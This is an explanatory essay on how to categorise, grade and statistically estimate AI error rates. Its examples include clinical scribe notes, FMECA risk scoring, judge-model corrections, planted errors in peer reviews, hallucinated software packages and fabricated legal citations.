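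All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells a system of this kind, and its own senior clinicians decided the final labels. The counts are unusually detailed and still worth considering. But whether an error "could" change a patient's treatment is a matter of judgement, and an independent team might have graded some errors more harshly.

### The same categories in a Japanese hospital

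A general hospital in Kyoto uses a commercial AI service to draft discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients from their health records. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026), both physical therapists at the hospital, applied Asgari and colleagues' categories to 11 randomly chosen drafts. They checked the drafts separately and listed 24 possible errors between them. After discussion they kept 20, of which 19 were hallucinations and one was a major omission. Nine of the 11 drafts had at least one error.

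| Type of hallucination | Number in Kyoto | Major | Share in Kyoto | Share in Asgari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 12 | 5 | 63% | 17% |
| Fabrication | 6 | 5 | 32% | 43% |
| Causality | 1 | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Negation | 0 | – | 0% | 29% |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Asgari and colleagues used "contextual" for notes that mixed unrelated topics, but the contextual errors in Kyoto were typically old information that the draft presented as current, such as an early test score or the amount of help a patient had needed weeks before. The 63% and the 17% therefore describe different errors. A new category for outdated information would have been clearer, and developers would have known what to fix.

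Eleven drafts are too few to rank the categories by harm. Five of the six fabrications were major, including non-existent illnesses, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. Five of the 12 contextual errors were major. If both types were equally likely to be major, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 12% of the time.

The absence of negations is stronger evidence. If 29% of hallucinations in Kyoto were negations, as in the earlier study, a sample of 19 would contain none about once in 700 tries. That figure treats the errors as independent, which errors in the same draft probably aren't, so the real odds are less extreme. Still, the mix of errors seems to differ between the two kinds of document, possibly because patients in a consultation answer "no" to many questions, which gives a model many chances to get a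 denial wrong. The language, the AI system and the source material also differed, and Nakano and Imura warn against comparing their figures directly with the earlier ones.

A hospital can reasonably borrow categories as a first list of errors to look for if it reads its own model's outputs and rewrites the definitions that don't fit, but it can't borrow the frequencies. The rule for major errors needed less change. Nakano and Imura only had to specify what "management" meant for their patients, such as planning rehabilitation and handing over care.

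They dropped the original study's finer, five-level scale of harm, reasoning that a rehabilitation summary is unlikely to lead directly to death or permanent disability. This saved work, but it assumes in advance how severe the harm can be, which the scale was meant to measure. A frail patient could have a fatal fall if the summary wrongly stated that she could walk without help.

### How far graders agree

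Annotators who agree on the kind of error can still disagree about its severity. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists used the same definitions to grade the risk posed by 55 computer-generated chest X-ray reports. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.30, or 0.45 in a weighted version that counts close grades as partial agreement.

Written examples for each grade may help. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives a judge model examples of the lowest, middle and highest grades in each category. Among treatment instructions, for instance, "stop your insulin" gets a 5, the highest grade, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse gets a 1. A grader can use these examples like the near misses in a codebook, by asking which one an error most resembles.

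Graders should also not know which system made the error, since they may be lenient with one they trust. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), three radiologists graded wrong answers without knowing how the models had performed. The final grade was the one most of them chose, or the middle one if all three differed.

Language models can do some of the grading, but they may grade too many facts as critical. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had two models and a clinician use the same rubric to grade 20 facts from clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models' joint grade matched the clinician's for 14 facts and was one step away for the other six. But the models graded seven facts as critical, while the clinician graded only four that way, including three of the models' seven. A count of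 critical errors based on the models' grades could therefore be much too high, although 20 facts and one clinician are too few to show by how much.

Many studies don't grade severity. The review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* found that only six studies, a fifth of the total, analysed failures, and only one examined the risk to patients. Some later work reports errors by section instead. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians checked summaries of 30 hospital letters for missing, irrelevant and hallucinated information. The medication section had the most hallucinations and the least agreement among the clinicians. This is a useful warning, but counting errors by section doesn't separate a wrong dose of warfarin from a wrong dose of a vitamin, which is usually less harmful.

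### Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis

To judge the risk of an error, a hospital needs to know how severe it is, how often it occurs, and whether anyone would notice it in time. Asgari and colleagues combined the first two in a matrix with five levels of harm and five levels of likelihood. The lowest level of likelihood is for errors that occur in under 1% of notes, a rate that is hard to establish from the 25 notes in each experiment.

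Engineers use a method that covers all three, called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). It dates from a 1949 American military standard, and NASA later used it in the Apollo programme (*Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process*, 2021). A team lists the ways a system can fail, works out the effects of each failure, and rates each one to decide which to deal with first.

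*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. A panel of eight experts from several disciplines drew up 14 failure modes from earlier research and their own discussions, and made five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers applied the framework to 36 summaries that an open model had written from the real records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals.

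The reviewers worked independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved in the second round, when it was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on severity and detectability. They rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100.

These results are encouraging because the two radiologists in *TransXplainRRG* struggled with severity. But agreement and ease of use don't establish that the errors rated highest are the ones that injure patients. The summaries also covered only four patients, so they can't have included many of the situations where a model might fail. A hospital could test the ratings further by comparing them with reports of real incidents. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) made that kind of comparison in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* for two analyses of a British hospital's use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

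The traditional way to combine the three ratings is to multiply them. The result is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = O \times S \times D$$

$O$ is the rating for occurrence, $S$ for severity and $D$ for detectability. A high $D$ means the failure is likely to go unnoticed. The team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

### The trouble with multiplying ratings

The ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. *Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance*, which concerns a use of the method in farming, objects that multiplying these ranks treats them as measured quantities.

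Multiplying the scores can give a possibly fatal error the same priority as a trivial one. In the invented clinic note, a wrong warfarin dose might score 5 for severity on a five-point scale, 1 for occurrence because it is rare, and 4 for detectability because 8 mg looks plausible, which gives a product of 20. A wrong occupation might score 1 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 4 for detectability, which also gives 20.

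A team could just as well label the five levels of severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, because the order would be the same. The warfarin error would then score 64 and the occupation error would still score 20. So the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of labels.

Ties like the one between the dose and the occupation are common because three five-point ratings can combine in 125 ways but give only 30 different products. *An optimized fuzzy logic model for proactive maintenance* (2022) lists duplicate scores among the standard criticisms of the method, along with the formula's lack of any analytical basis. Fixed cut-offs are another problem. *ABCD* (2024), which uses five-point ratings to assess anomalies, gives 25 or less as an example of low risk. Under that rule, a failure of the highest severity counts as low risk if its other two ratings are 5 and 1.

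Tying the ratings to real frequencies doesn't solve this. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) uses established ten-point scales to assess checks on proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment. The steps on these scales are very uneven. An occurrence rating of 1 means a frequency of 0.01% and a 5 means up to 0.2%, while a detectability rating of 2 means that 0.2% of failures go unnoticed and a 9 means that 20% do.

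If two failures are equally severe, the one with the higher product of occurrence and detectability scores has the higher priority. A failure with an occurrence of 5 and a detectability of 2 (product 10) therefore ranks above one with an occurrence of 1 and a detectability of 9 (product 9). But the first happens and goes unnoticed at most 4 times in a million (0.2% × 0.2%), whereas the second does so 20 times in a million (0.01% × 20%).

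Emert and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not calibrated probabilities. They keep the multiplication so their results fit with earlier work, and use it mainly to compare the same 44 failures with and without each kind of check. One kind of check lowered the total score by 40%, but that doesn't mean it would prevent 40% of injuries.

The method can be useful without the final number, because it makes a team think about the worst failures in advance. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* tested a system that explains heart scans to patients, and named three failures to watch for before testing began: invented clinical implications, missed changes over time, and misread numbers. One report then contained a wrong inference that the patient had been treated with a pacemaker, which is close to an invented clinical implication.

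*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* summarises severity more simply by giving each response the grade of its worst error, and separately reports how many categories of error the response contains. Grading by the worst error avoids arithmetic on ordinal grades and prevents several trivial errors from adding up to a grave one. But a response with one potentially fatal error gets the same grade as a response with three. For a whole system, reporting the number of errors at each severity level is more informative, as in the table for systems A and B.

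A hospital can also replace the ratings for occurrence and detectability with measured proportions, which it can multiply meaningfully. Suppose doctors check every draft by the two scribes before signing it. System B's major errors are mostly glaring, such as a pregnancy in an 80-year-old, and the doctors catch 90% of them. System A's are mostly plausible wrong doses, and the doctors catch only half. The signed notes then contain 3 of B's 30 major errors and 5 of A's 10, so B is the safer system. A hospital could measure how many errors its own doctors catch by planting some in practice drafts and counting how many the doctors correct.

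## Measuring how often each kind of error occurs

To measure error rates instead of relying on ratings, a hospital first has to decide what to count. It also has to check far more notes than its doctors can read, so it needs to use a detector and account for the detector's mistakes.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Many legal research tools search a collection of laws for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which writes an answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed answers from eight such systems. Each system pairs one of two search methods, BM25 (which matches words) or E5 (which matches meaning), with one of four models. The main set has 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code.

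An automated pipeline split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the legal evidence. From its labels, Das and colleagues calculated the share of claims that were hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. Their loose count includes claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, while their strict count includes only contradictions. These are the results for four of the systems on the GDPR questions:

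| System | Claims per answer | Claims, loose | Answers, loose | Claims, strict | Answers, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 3.4% | 24.1% |

With BM25 and GPT-5, 1.5% of claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. An answer with 18 claims has 18 chances to include one, so a low rate per claim can still affect many answers. A lawyer who relies on whole answers needs to know the rate per answer.

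The rate per answer penalises long answers, though. The two GPT-4 systems have nearly the same rate per claim, but the BM25 version has errors in 31% of its answers and the E5 version in 20%, probably because the BM25 version's answers are twice as long. Someone who chose the E5 version for its lower rate per answer might get answers that leave out half of the relevant law.

Errors also cluster. BM25 with GPT-5 made 51 hallucinated claims in 30 of its 149 GDPR answers: 15 answers had one, 11 had two, three had three and one had five. If the errors had fallen at random, they would have affected about 43 answers. The hallucination rate also depends on how it is averaged. The 1.5% is the mean of each answer's percentage, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the claims gives 51 out of about 2,670, or 1.9%.

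The strict rates are less trustworthy. A contradicted claim counts as hallucinated under both rules, so the strict rate should never exceed the loose one. Yet on the civil code, BM25 with GPT-5 has errors in 8.3% of answers by the loose rule and 16.6% by the strict rule, and the strict rate is also higher for three other systems. Das and colleagues take the two measures from different earlier papers, so different software may have labelled the claims. They also leave expert review of the labels for future work.

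The rates also depend heavily on the questions. On 142 new questions written by a legal expert, BM25 with GPT-5 had errors in 33.8% of its civil code answers, four times its rate on the original questions. It had been the best or joint best system on both bodies of law, but on the new questions it did worse than both GPT-4 systems. Das and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the systems kept their ranking, and the ones using Llama did stay near the bottom.

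The most useful denominator for a single kind of error is often the number of chances to make it. Suppose an AI scribe gets 2% of drug doses wrong, and an update then makes it leave out half of the drugs. Wrong doses per note fall by half, although the scribe is no more accurate on doses and its notes are worse. The error rate per recorded dose stays at 2%, and a separate count of missing drugs would show how the notes got worse.

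### Rules for facts that software can look up

The right detector depends on the kind of error. If a computer can look up the answer, a few lines of code are cheaper and more predictable than a judge model.

| Kind of error | What to check | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Invented software package | Whether the name is in the registry | Rule |
| Dead link in a news answer | Whether the address loads | Rule |
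| Wrong drug dose | Whether the note matches the prescription | Rule if the record has a field for doses, otherwise a judge |
| Illness attributed to the wrong relative | Whom the patient was talking about | Judge |
| Narrowed risk assessment | Whether the new wording keeps the psychiatrist's meaning | Judge |

Software packages are the best-studied example. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and publish malware under it, which someone may then install.

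In a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, 16 models wrote 576,000 code samples. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that, on average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names and open models invented 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives an overall rate of 19.7%, which mostly reflects the open models.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names each model generated did not exist, about the same rate as for the better commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, was no longer an outlier, at 4.8%.

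The comparison between models also depends on whether errors are counted per package name or per response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package name (5.0%) but the lowest per response (2.2%). It declined to answer or gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package.

Even a yes-or-no look-up can give the wrong answer. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper checked package names against lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. They also confused the name used to install a package with the name used in code. For example, a programmer installs opencv-python but refers to it in code as "cv2", so a simple check would count correct code as a hallucination.

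The version from November 2026 checks the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compares each package's creation date with the date of the model's response, because a package created later didn't exist when the model recommended it. These changes cut every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 names removed were ones that code uses to import real packages, such as "cv2".

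Another 44 were names that no registry would accept. Removing them makes sense in a study of attacks, because an attacker couldn't register them, but a programmer who tried to install one would still get an error message. So even this simple rule depends on a decision about what counts as an error.

Leaving out one check can greatly increase the measured error rate. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of their package names were invented. Without a check for modules that come with the programming language, the figure would have been 32.3%.

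A rule also detects only the problems it was written to find. At least 23 of the names in Churilov's study had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. A package that exists and is safe can still be wrong for the task.

Rules need test cases but few labels. For every condition, Husain and Shankar recommend at least one example that should pass and one that should fail, plus any awkward cases from the reading stage. For packages, "cv2" would be an awkward case.

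### Judge models for errors that need interpretation

Checking whether "does not express any suicidal thoughts" keeps the meaning of "no suicidality" requires interpreting the words, not just looking them up. A judge model can do this for thousands of notes. *AI Evals* recommends a separate pass/fail judge for each kind of error, given only the parts of the record it needs. It warns that the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error at once. Judges also need regular maintenance, so it makes sense to try fixing the product's prompt first and build judges only for errors that persist.

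A judge isn't always better than a rule when both are possible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used both to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. On Yelp listings, a rule that compared words did slightly better than the judge. The judge's error rate ranged from 2% on the MovieLens film catalogue to 22% on Amazon products, so its error rate on one kind of material may be a poor guide to its error rate on another.

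Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 examples for each kind of error, labelled by a trusted expert. They divide these into three sets:

- The training set (10–20%) supplies examples for the judge's prompt.
- The development set (40–45%) is for comparing the judge's verdicts with the expert's and improving the prompt.
- The test set (40–45%) stays unused until the judge is finished.

The last set matters because each change to the prompt fits the judge a little more closely to the development examples, so its score on them may end up too high.

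Husain and Shankar want the development and test sets to each have 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures where possible, so each set needs at least 60 examples. A total of 100 labelled examples is too few, because the test set would have at most 45. Having 60 in each set requires at least 134 labelled examples, of which at least 60 must contain the error. If the error occurs in 1% of notes, an expert would have to read about 6,000 random notes to find 60 with the error.

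The expert should also label the examples without seeing the judge's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed these verdicts, which may have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose a clinic has 1,600 notes and a judge that looks for one kind of error, a relative's illness attributed to the patient. The judge flags 160 notes, or 10%. Some of those flags are false, and the judge has missed some real errors, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

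The clinic can correct for this if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Let $\theta$ be the true share of notes with the error. The judge flags a share $Se$ (its sensitivity) of those notes. It also wrongly flags a share $1 - Sp$ of the rest, where $Sp$ is its specificity. The flagged rate $p$ is therefore

$$p = \theta \, Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp) = \theta\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

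$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. (They estimate the share of correct answers instead of errors, so their sensitivity is the specificity here.)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%, which is 100 of the 1,600 notes. The judge correctly flags 85 of these and wrongly flags 75 of the other 1,500, so about 47% of its flags are false.

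If the specificity is instead 0.90, the top of the fraction becomes 0.10 + 0.90 − 1, which is zero. A judge that wrongly flags a tenth of good notes would flag 160 notes even if none contained the error. Lowering the specificity by five percentage points therefore changes the estimate from 100 bad notes to none.

A typical test set can't measure specificity that precisely. Suppose the clinic tries the judge on 40 error-free notes and it wrongly flags two, for a measured specificity of 95%. A judge with a true specificity of 90% would do at least that well 22% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 83% to 99%.

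### Which notes the expert should label

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the confidence interval of the corrected rate that accounts for random variation in both the flagged rate and the labelled examples. For the clinic, with 40 error-free notes and 40 that contain the error, the interval runs from 0% to 13%. More labels narrow the interval only if they are of the right kind. The first three rows of this table use their formula, and the rest are approximate calculations for the same judge and true rate of 6.25%.

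| What the expert labels | Notes labelled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 error-free notes and 40 with the error | 80 | 0–13% |
| 40 error-free notes and 400 with the error | 440 | 0–12% |
| 400 error-free notes and 40 with the error | 440 | 3–10% |
| 440 random notes, without using the judge | 440 | 4–9% |
| 440 random notes, combined with the judge's flags | 440 | 4–8% |
| All 160 flagged notes and 40 others with the error | 200 | 5–8% |

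Labelling another 360 notes with the error hardly narrows the interval, while labelling another 360 without it narrows the interval by about half. When an error is rare, almost all the uncertainty comes from false alarms, because there are so many notes without the error to flag by mistake. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

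The fourth row shows that using a judge does not always improve the estimate. In that case, an expert who labelled 440 random notes and counted the errors would get a better estimate than the corrected rate from the same number of labels.

The fifth row uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the expert's count and adjusts it with the judge's flags. Suppose the expert finds the error in 7% of the random notes. The judge flags 11% of those notes but only 10% of all the clinic's notes, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many errors. The estimate is then

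$$7\% + \lambda\,(10\% - 11\%)$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the expert's. Here it is about 0.5, so the estimate is 6.5%. With a useless judge, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the expert's count would stand.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to work out when this is worth doing. As a rule of thumb, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and a person's should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The clinic's judge barely qualifies, at 0.42. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, calculates the intervals but doesn't report any from fewer than 15 human labels.

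The last row gives the narrowest interval with fewer than half as many labels. The expert checks every flagged note and confirms 85 errors. Since the judge catches 85% of errors, the total must be about 85 / 0.85, or 100. This method doesn't require knowing the judge's specificity, because the expert removes the false alarms. It suits rare errors especially well, and the clinic can also correct the 85 notes.

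However, the method assumes that the 40 notes used to measure sensitivity are typical of notes with the error. If the clinic found them through complaints, or through the judge itself, their errors may be unusually easy to spot. The judge would then seem to catch more errors than it does, and the estimated error rate would be too low.

All these intervals also assume that the notes are independent, which they may not be if several come from the same patient. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the two comments in each of 65,704 pairs, from 82 scientific papers, were similar. To calculate the intervals, it repeatedly drew whole papers at random instead of single pairs, and varied the sensitivity and specificity each time. A hospital could do the same with patients.

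### Comparing two models

A clinic that tests a new scribe may want to reuse the judge's sensitivity and specificity measured on the old scribe's notes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. In one test, a judge model graded two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, was 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's.

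| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The uncorrected grades rank the wrong model higher, and correcting them with shared error rates makes the mistake worse. Using separate error rates avoids the false confidence but gives an interval too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference ranks the models correctly, although it overstates the better model's lead.

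Lee and colleagues prefer the classical correction because it still works when the share of errors in the labelled examples differs from the share in the outputs being measured. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that case. This advantage helps with rare errors, since the clinic can label a set with extra errors in it. But it holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled examples as on the measured outputs. They differed in the biology test, so a clinic comparing two scribes should label a random sample from each.

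That sample can't be tiny. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results for two versions of a system separately, using 48 labelled examples for each. The interval for the difference between the versions ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, which is too wide to be much use for comparing them.

A judge's scores need correction even when they agree closely with people's. Arawjo simulated studies that compare conditions using a judge's raw scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". A consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias may produce a statistically significant difference. When labels were pass-or-fail and agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, some risk of false findings remained.

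### Planting errors on purpose

The best design for the clinic needs 40 notes that contain the error, and a rare error may not appear in that many. The clinic can instead make its own examples by planting errors in good notes, as researchers have done with legal texts. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale with peer reviews of scientific papers. They count a claim in a review as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicts it or doesn't support it.

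Lin and colleagues built their categories from the top down, starting with nine general types from earlier research, such as wrong numbers, exaggeration and reasoning errors. Three language models each split these into finer types. For example, "number" led to "year discrepancy" and then to "citation year substitution". The team kept a type from the main model's list only if at least one other model had proposed something similar. Models then checked about 86,800 pairs of types for overlaps, and human experts decided what to do with the 434 pairs the models flagged. The final tree has 205 types at its finest level.

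This approach is nearly the reverse of open coding, because the categories came from model-generated suggestions of what could go wrong in a review. It covers errors that a small sample would miss, but it may include errors that rarely occur and omit some that do occur.

Lin and colleagues planted the errors in reviews from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They used only reviews that agreed with the final summary of the paper's assessment, since these were less likely to contain mistakes already. A model matched each sentence with types of error that would fit it, so that a wrong number went into a sentence about results rather than one about writing style. The model Qwen3-32B then rewrote the sentence to include the error, and a further check discarded any rewrite that meant the same as the original.

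That last check shows that the meaning changed, but not that the new sentence is false. If a reviewer praises a paper's experiments and the rewrite changes "experiments" to "theory", the new sentence could also be true. Some of the planted errors may therefore not be errors, and a detector would be marked wrong for accepting them.

Lin and colleagues then trained detectors on the planted errors. The best detector, a version of Qwen3-32B, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 0.90 on whole reviews. GPT-5.2, without this training, reached 0.68.

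A detector trained this way might learn to recognise the style of the model that planted the errors instead of the errors. To test this, Lin and colleagues had two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, plant errors in the same way. The detector, trained only on Qwen's errors, did almost as well on Mistral's (its F1 score fell by one or two points out of 100) and slightly better on Llama's.

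This makes it unlikely that the detector relies on patterns specific to Qwen's writing. But all three models followed the same instructions, and in every test the false sentences came from a model while most of the correct ones came from people, so the detector could still be picking up signs of machine editing in general.

A test on real reviews avoids this problem. Two experts, working without any detector's output, compared 1,161 NeurIPS reviews with the papers and found 20 hallucinations, about one per 58 reviews. Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews.

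| Detector | Real errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 30.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 1.7% |

The trained detector found every real error, so it had learned more than signs of machine editing, but 93% of its flags were false. Lin and colleagues recommend it as a first filter because it reduces 1,161 reviews to 272 without losing any of the known errors. Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors but left only 20 reviews for a person to check, which would suit most people better unless missing an error has very serious consequences.

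Claude Opus 4.7 also flagged exactly the right share of reviews, 1.7%, but only because its three misses and three false alarms cancelled out.

These results can be used to test the correction formula. When Lin and colleagues tried the trained detector on planted errors in NeurIPS reviews, it had a sensitivity of 85%, and the other scores they report imply a specificity of about 87%. With those figures, the formula corrects a flagged rate of 23.4% to about 14%, but the true rate was 1.7%.

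The main problem is the detector's specificity, which was 78% on real reviews, compared with 87% on the test with planted errors. The detector found all 20 real errors, which is consistent with a true sensitivity between 83% and 100%. Planted errors can therefore help measure how many errors a detector catches, but the false alarm rate has to be measured on real outputs.

A second check on real reviews also found many false alarms. The detector searched 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, and experts inspected 200 consecutive flags, of which only 11 were genuine errors. In one, the reviewer named the model Phi-3 when the paper had used Phi-2. In another, the reviewer wrote that a method minimises a quantity that it maximises. Some false alarms came from reviewers who had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper itself. The planted errors included none of this kind, so the detector had no examples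 of how to treat them.

People wrote all of these real reviews, so the 1.7% is a rate of human error and does not measure how often AI reviewers hallucinate.

A clinic can avoid some of these problems by planting its own errors. One clinician can copy the form of errors that reviewers have already found in real notes, and a second can confirm that each altered note is now wrong. The clinic should also calculate sensitivity separately for each kind of error, because some are much harder to recognise than others. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to name the type of error in a planted sentence, its F1 score was 0.66 for wrong numbers and 0.15 for exaggeration. An average over both would depend mostly on how many of each the test contained.

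## A full example from law

Court filings give lawyers a supply of labelled errors that doctors mostly lack. The other side and the judge can check a filing's citations, and judges often describe the false ones in public orders. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for example, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT made up. One database now lists more than 1,600 court decisions worldwide that involve AI hallucinations, according to Steno's Dan Ivtsan in *Legal Reader*.

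*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) moves from incidents like these to measured error rates. It identifies over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and uses court records to define five categories of error. It then measures how often ChatGPT invents citations and, in a separate experiment, tests whether models can detect errors in legal briefs, using a new dataset called LePhantomCite.

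### Five categories from court filings

A typical American citation is *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). It starts with the name of the case, followed by the volume, the series of law reports and the first page, which readers use to find the decision. The next number is the page that supports the lawyer's point, and the parentheses contain the court and the year. A model can get any of these parts wrong, or get them all right and misstate what the court decided.

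| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case |
| Mismatched case name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a reference number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page reference | "830 F.3d at 511" instead of "830 F.3d at 514" |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff quoted a Supreme Court decision, *Chambers v. NASCO*, but the quoted words aren't in it |
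| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, which the decision doesn't discuss |

Four of these examples come from real filings, but Liu and colleagues planted the wrong page reference in a brief themselves. The court case they cite for that category concerns a lawyer who gave no page at all. It shows that judges want page references, but not that models get them wrong.

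The categories need different detectors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that a database look-up can catch a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but detecting the other three requires the text of the decision. The categories also differ in severity, since a misrepresented decision could change who wins, while a wrong page number wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time.

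All five categories describe citations that are in the brief, so leaving out a binding decision against the brief's own side does not count as an error. Similarly, a note that omits an allergy can get full marks for its claims.

### How often ChatGPT invented a case

For the first experiment, Liu and colleagues took filings in which AI had invented citations and wrote prompts that could have produced them. One prompt describes a woman who wants to sue without paying court fees. It lists her reasons for objecting to a judge's recommendation against her and asks for a formal objection that cites relevant cases. The eight models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point. They answered the same 92 prompts and produced over 8,000 citations.

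The team checked the citations against CourtListener, a free nonprofit database, and Westlaw, a paid one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

| Model | Invented or mismatched citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 6.57% |

The rate fell to about a twentieth of its old level and then rose fivefold. Newer models cite lesser-known cases, which may explain part of the rise but can't explain all of it. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks that other courts had cited more than 500 times. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases, with a median as low as 105 citations, but one of them had the lowest error rate.

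Newer models also cite more cases per document. The average across all eight models was about 11. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 53% chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-5.1's error rate, and a 13% chance at GPT-4o's.

The experiment covers only two of the five categories, so its figures can't show whether GPT-5.1 misrepresents real cases less often than GPT-4o. The prompts come from filings where a model had already failed, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary legal work. The newest model tested is a year old.

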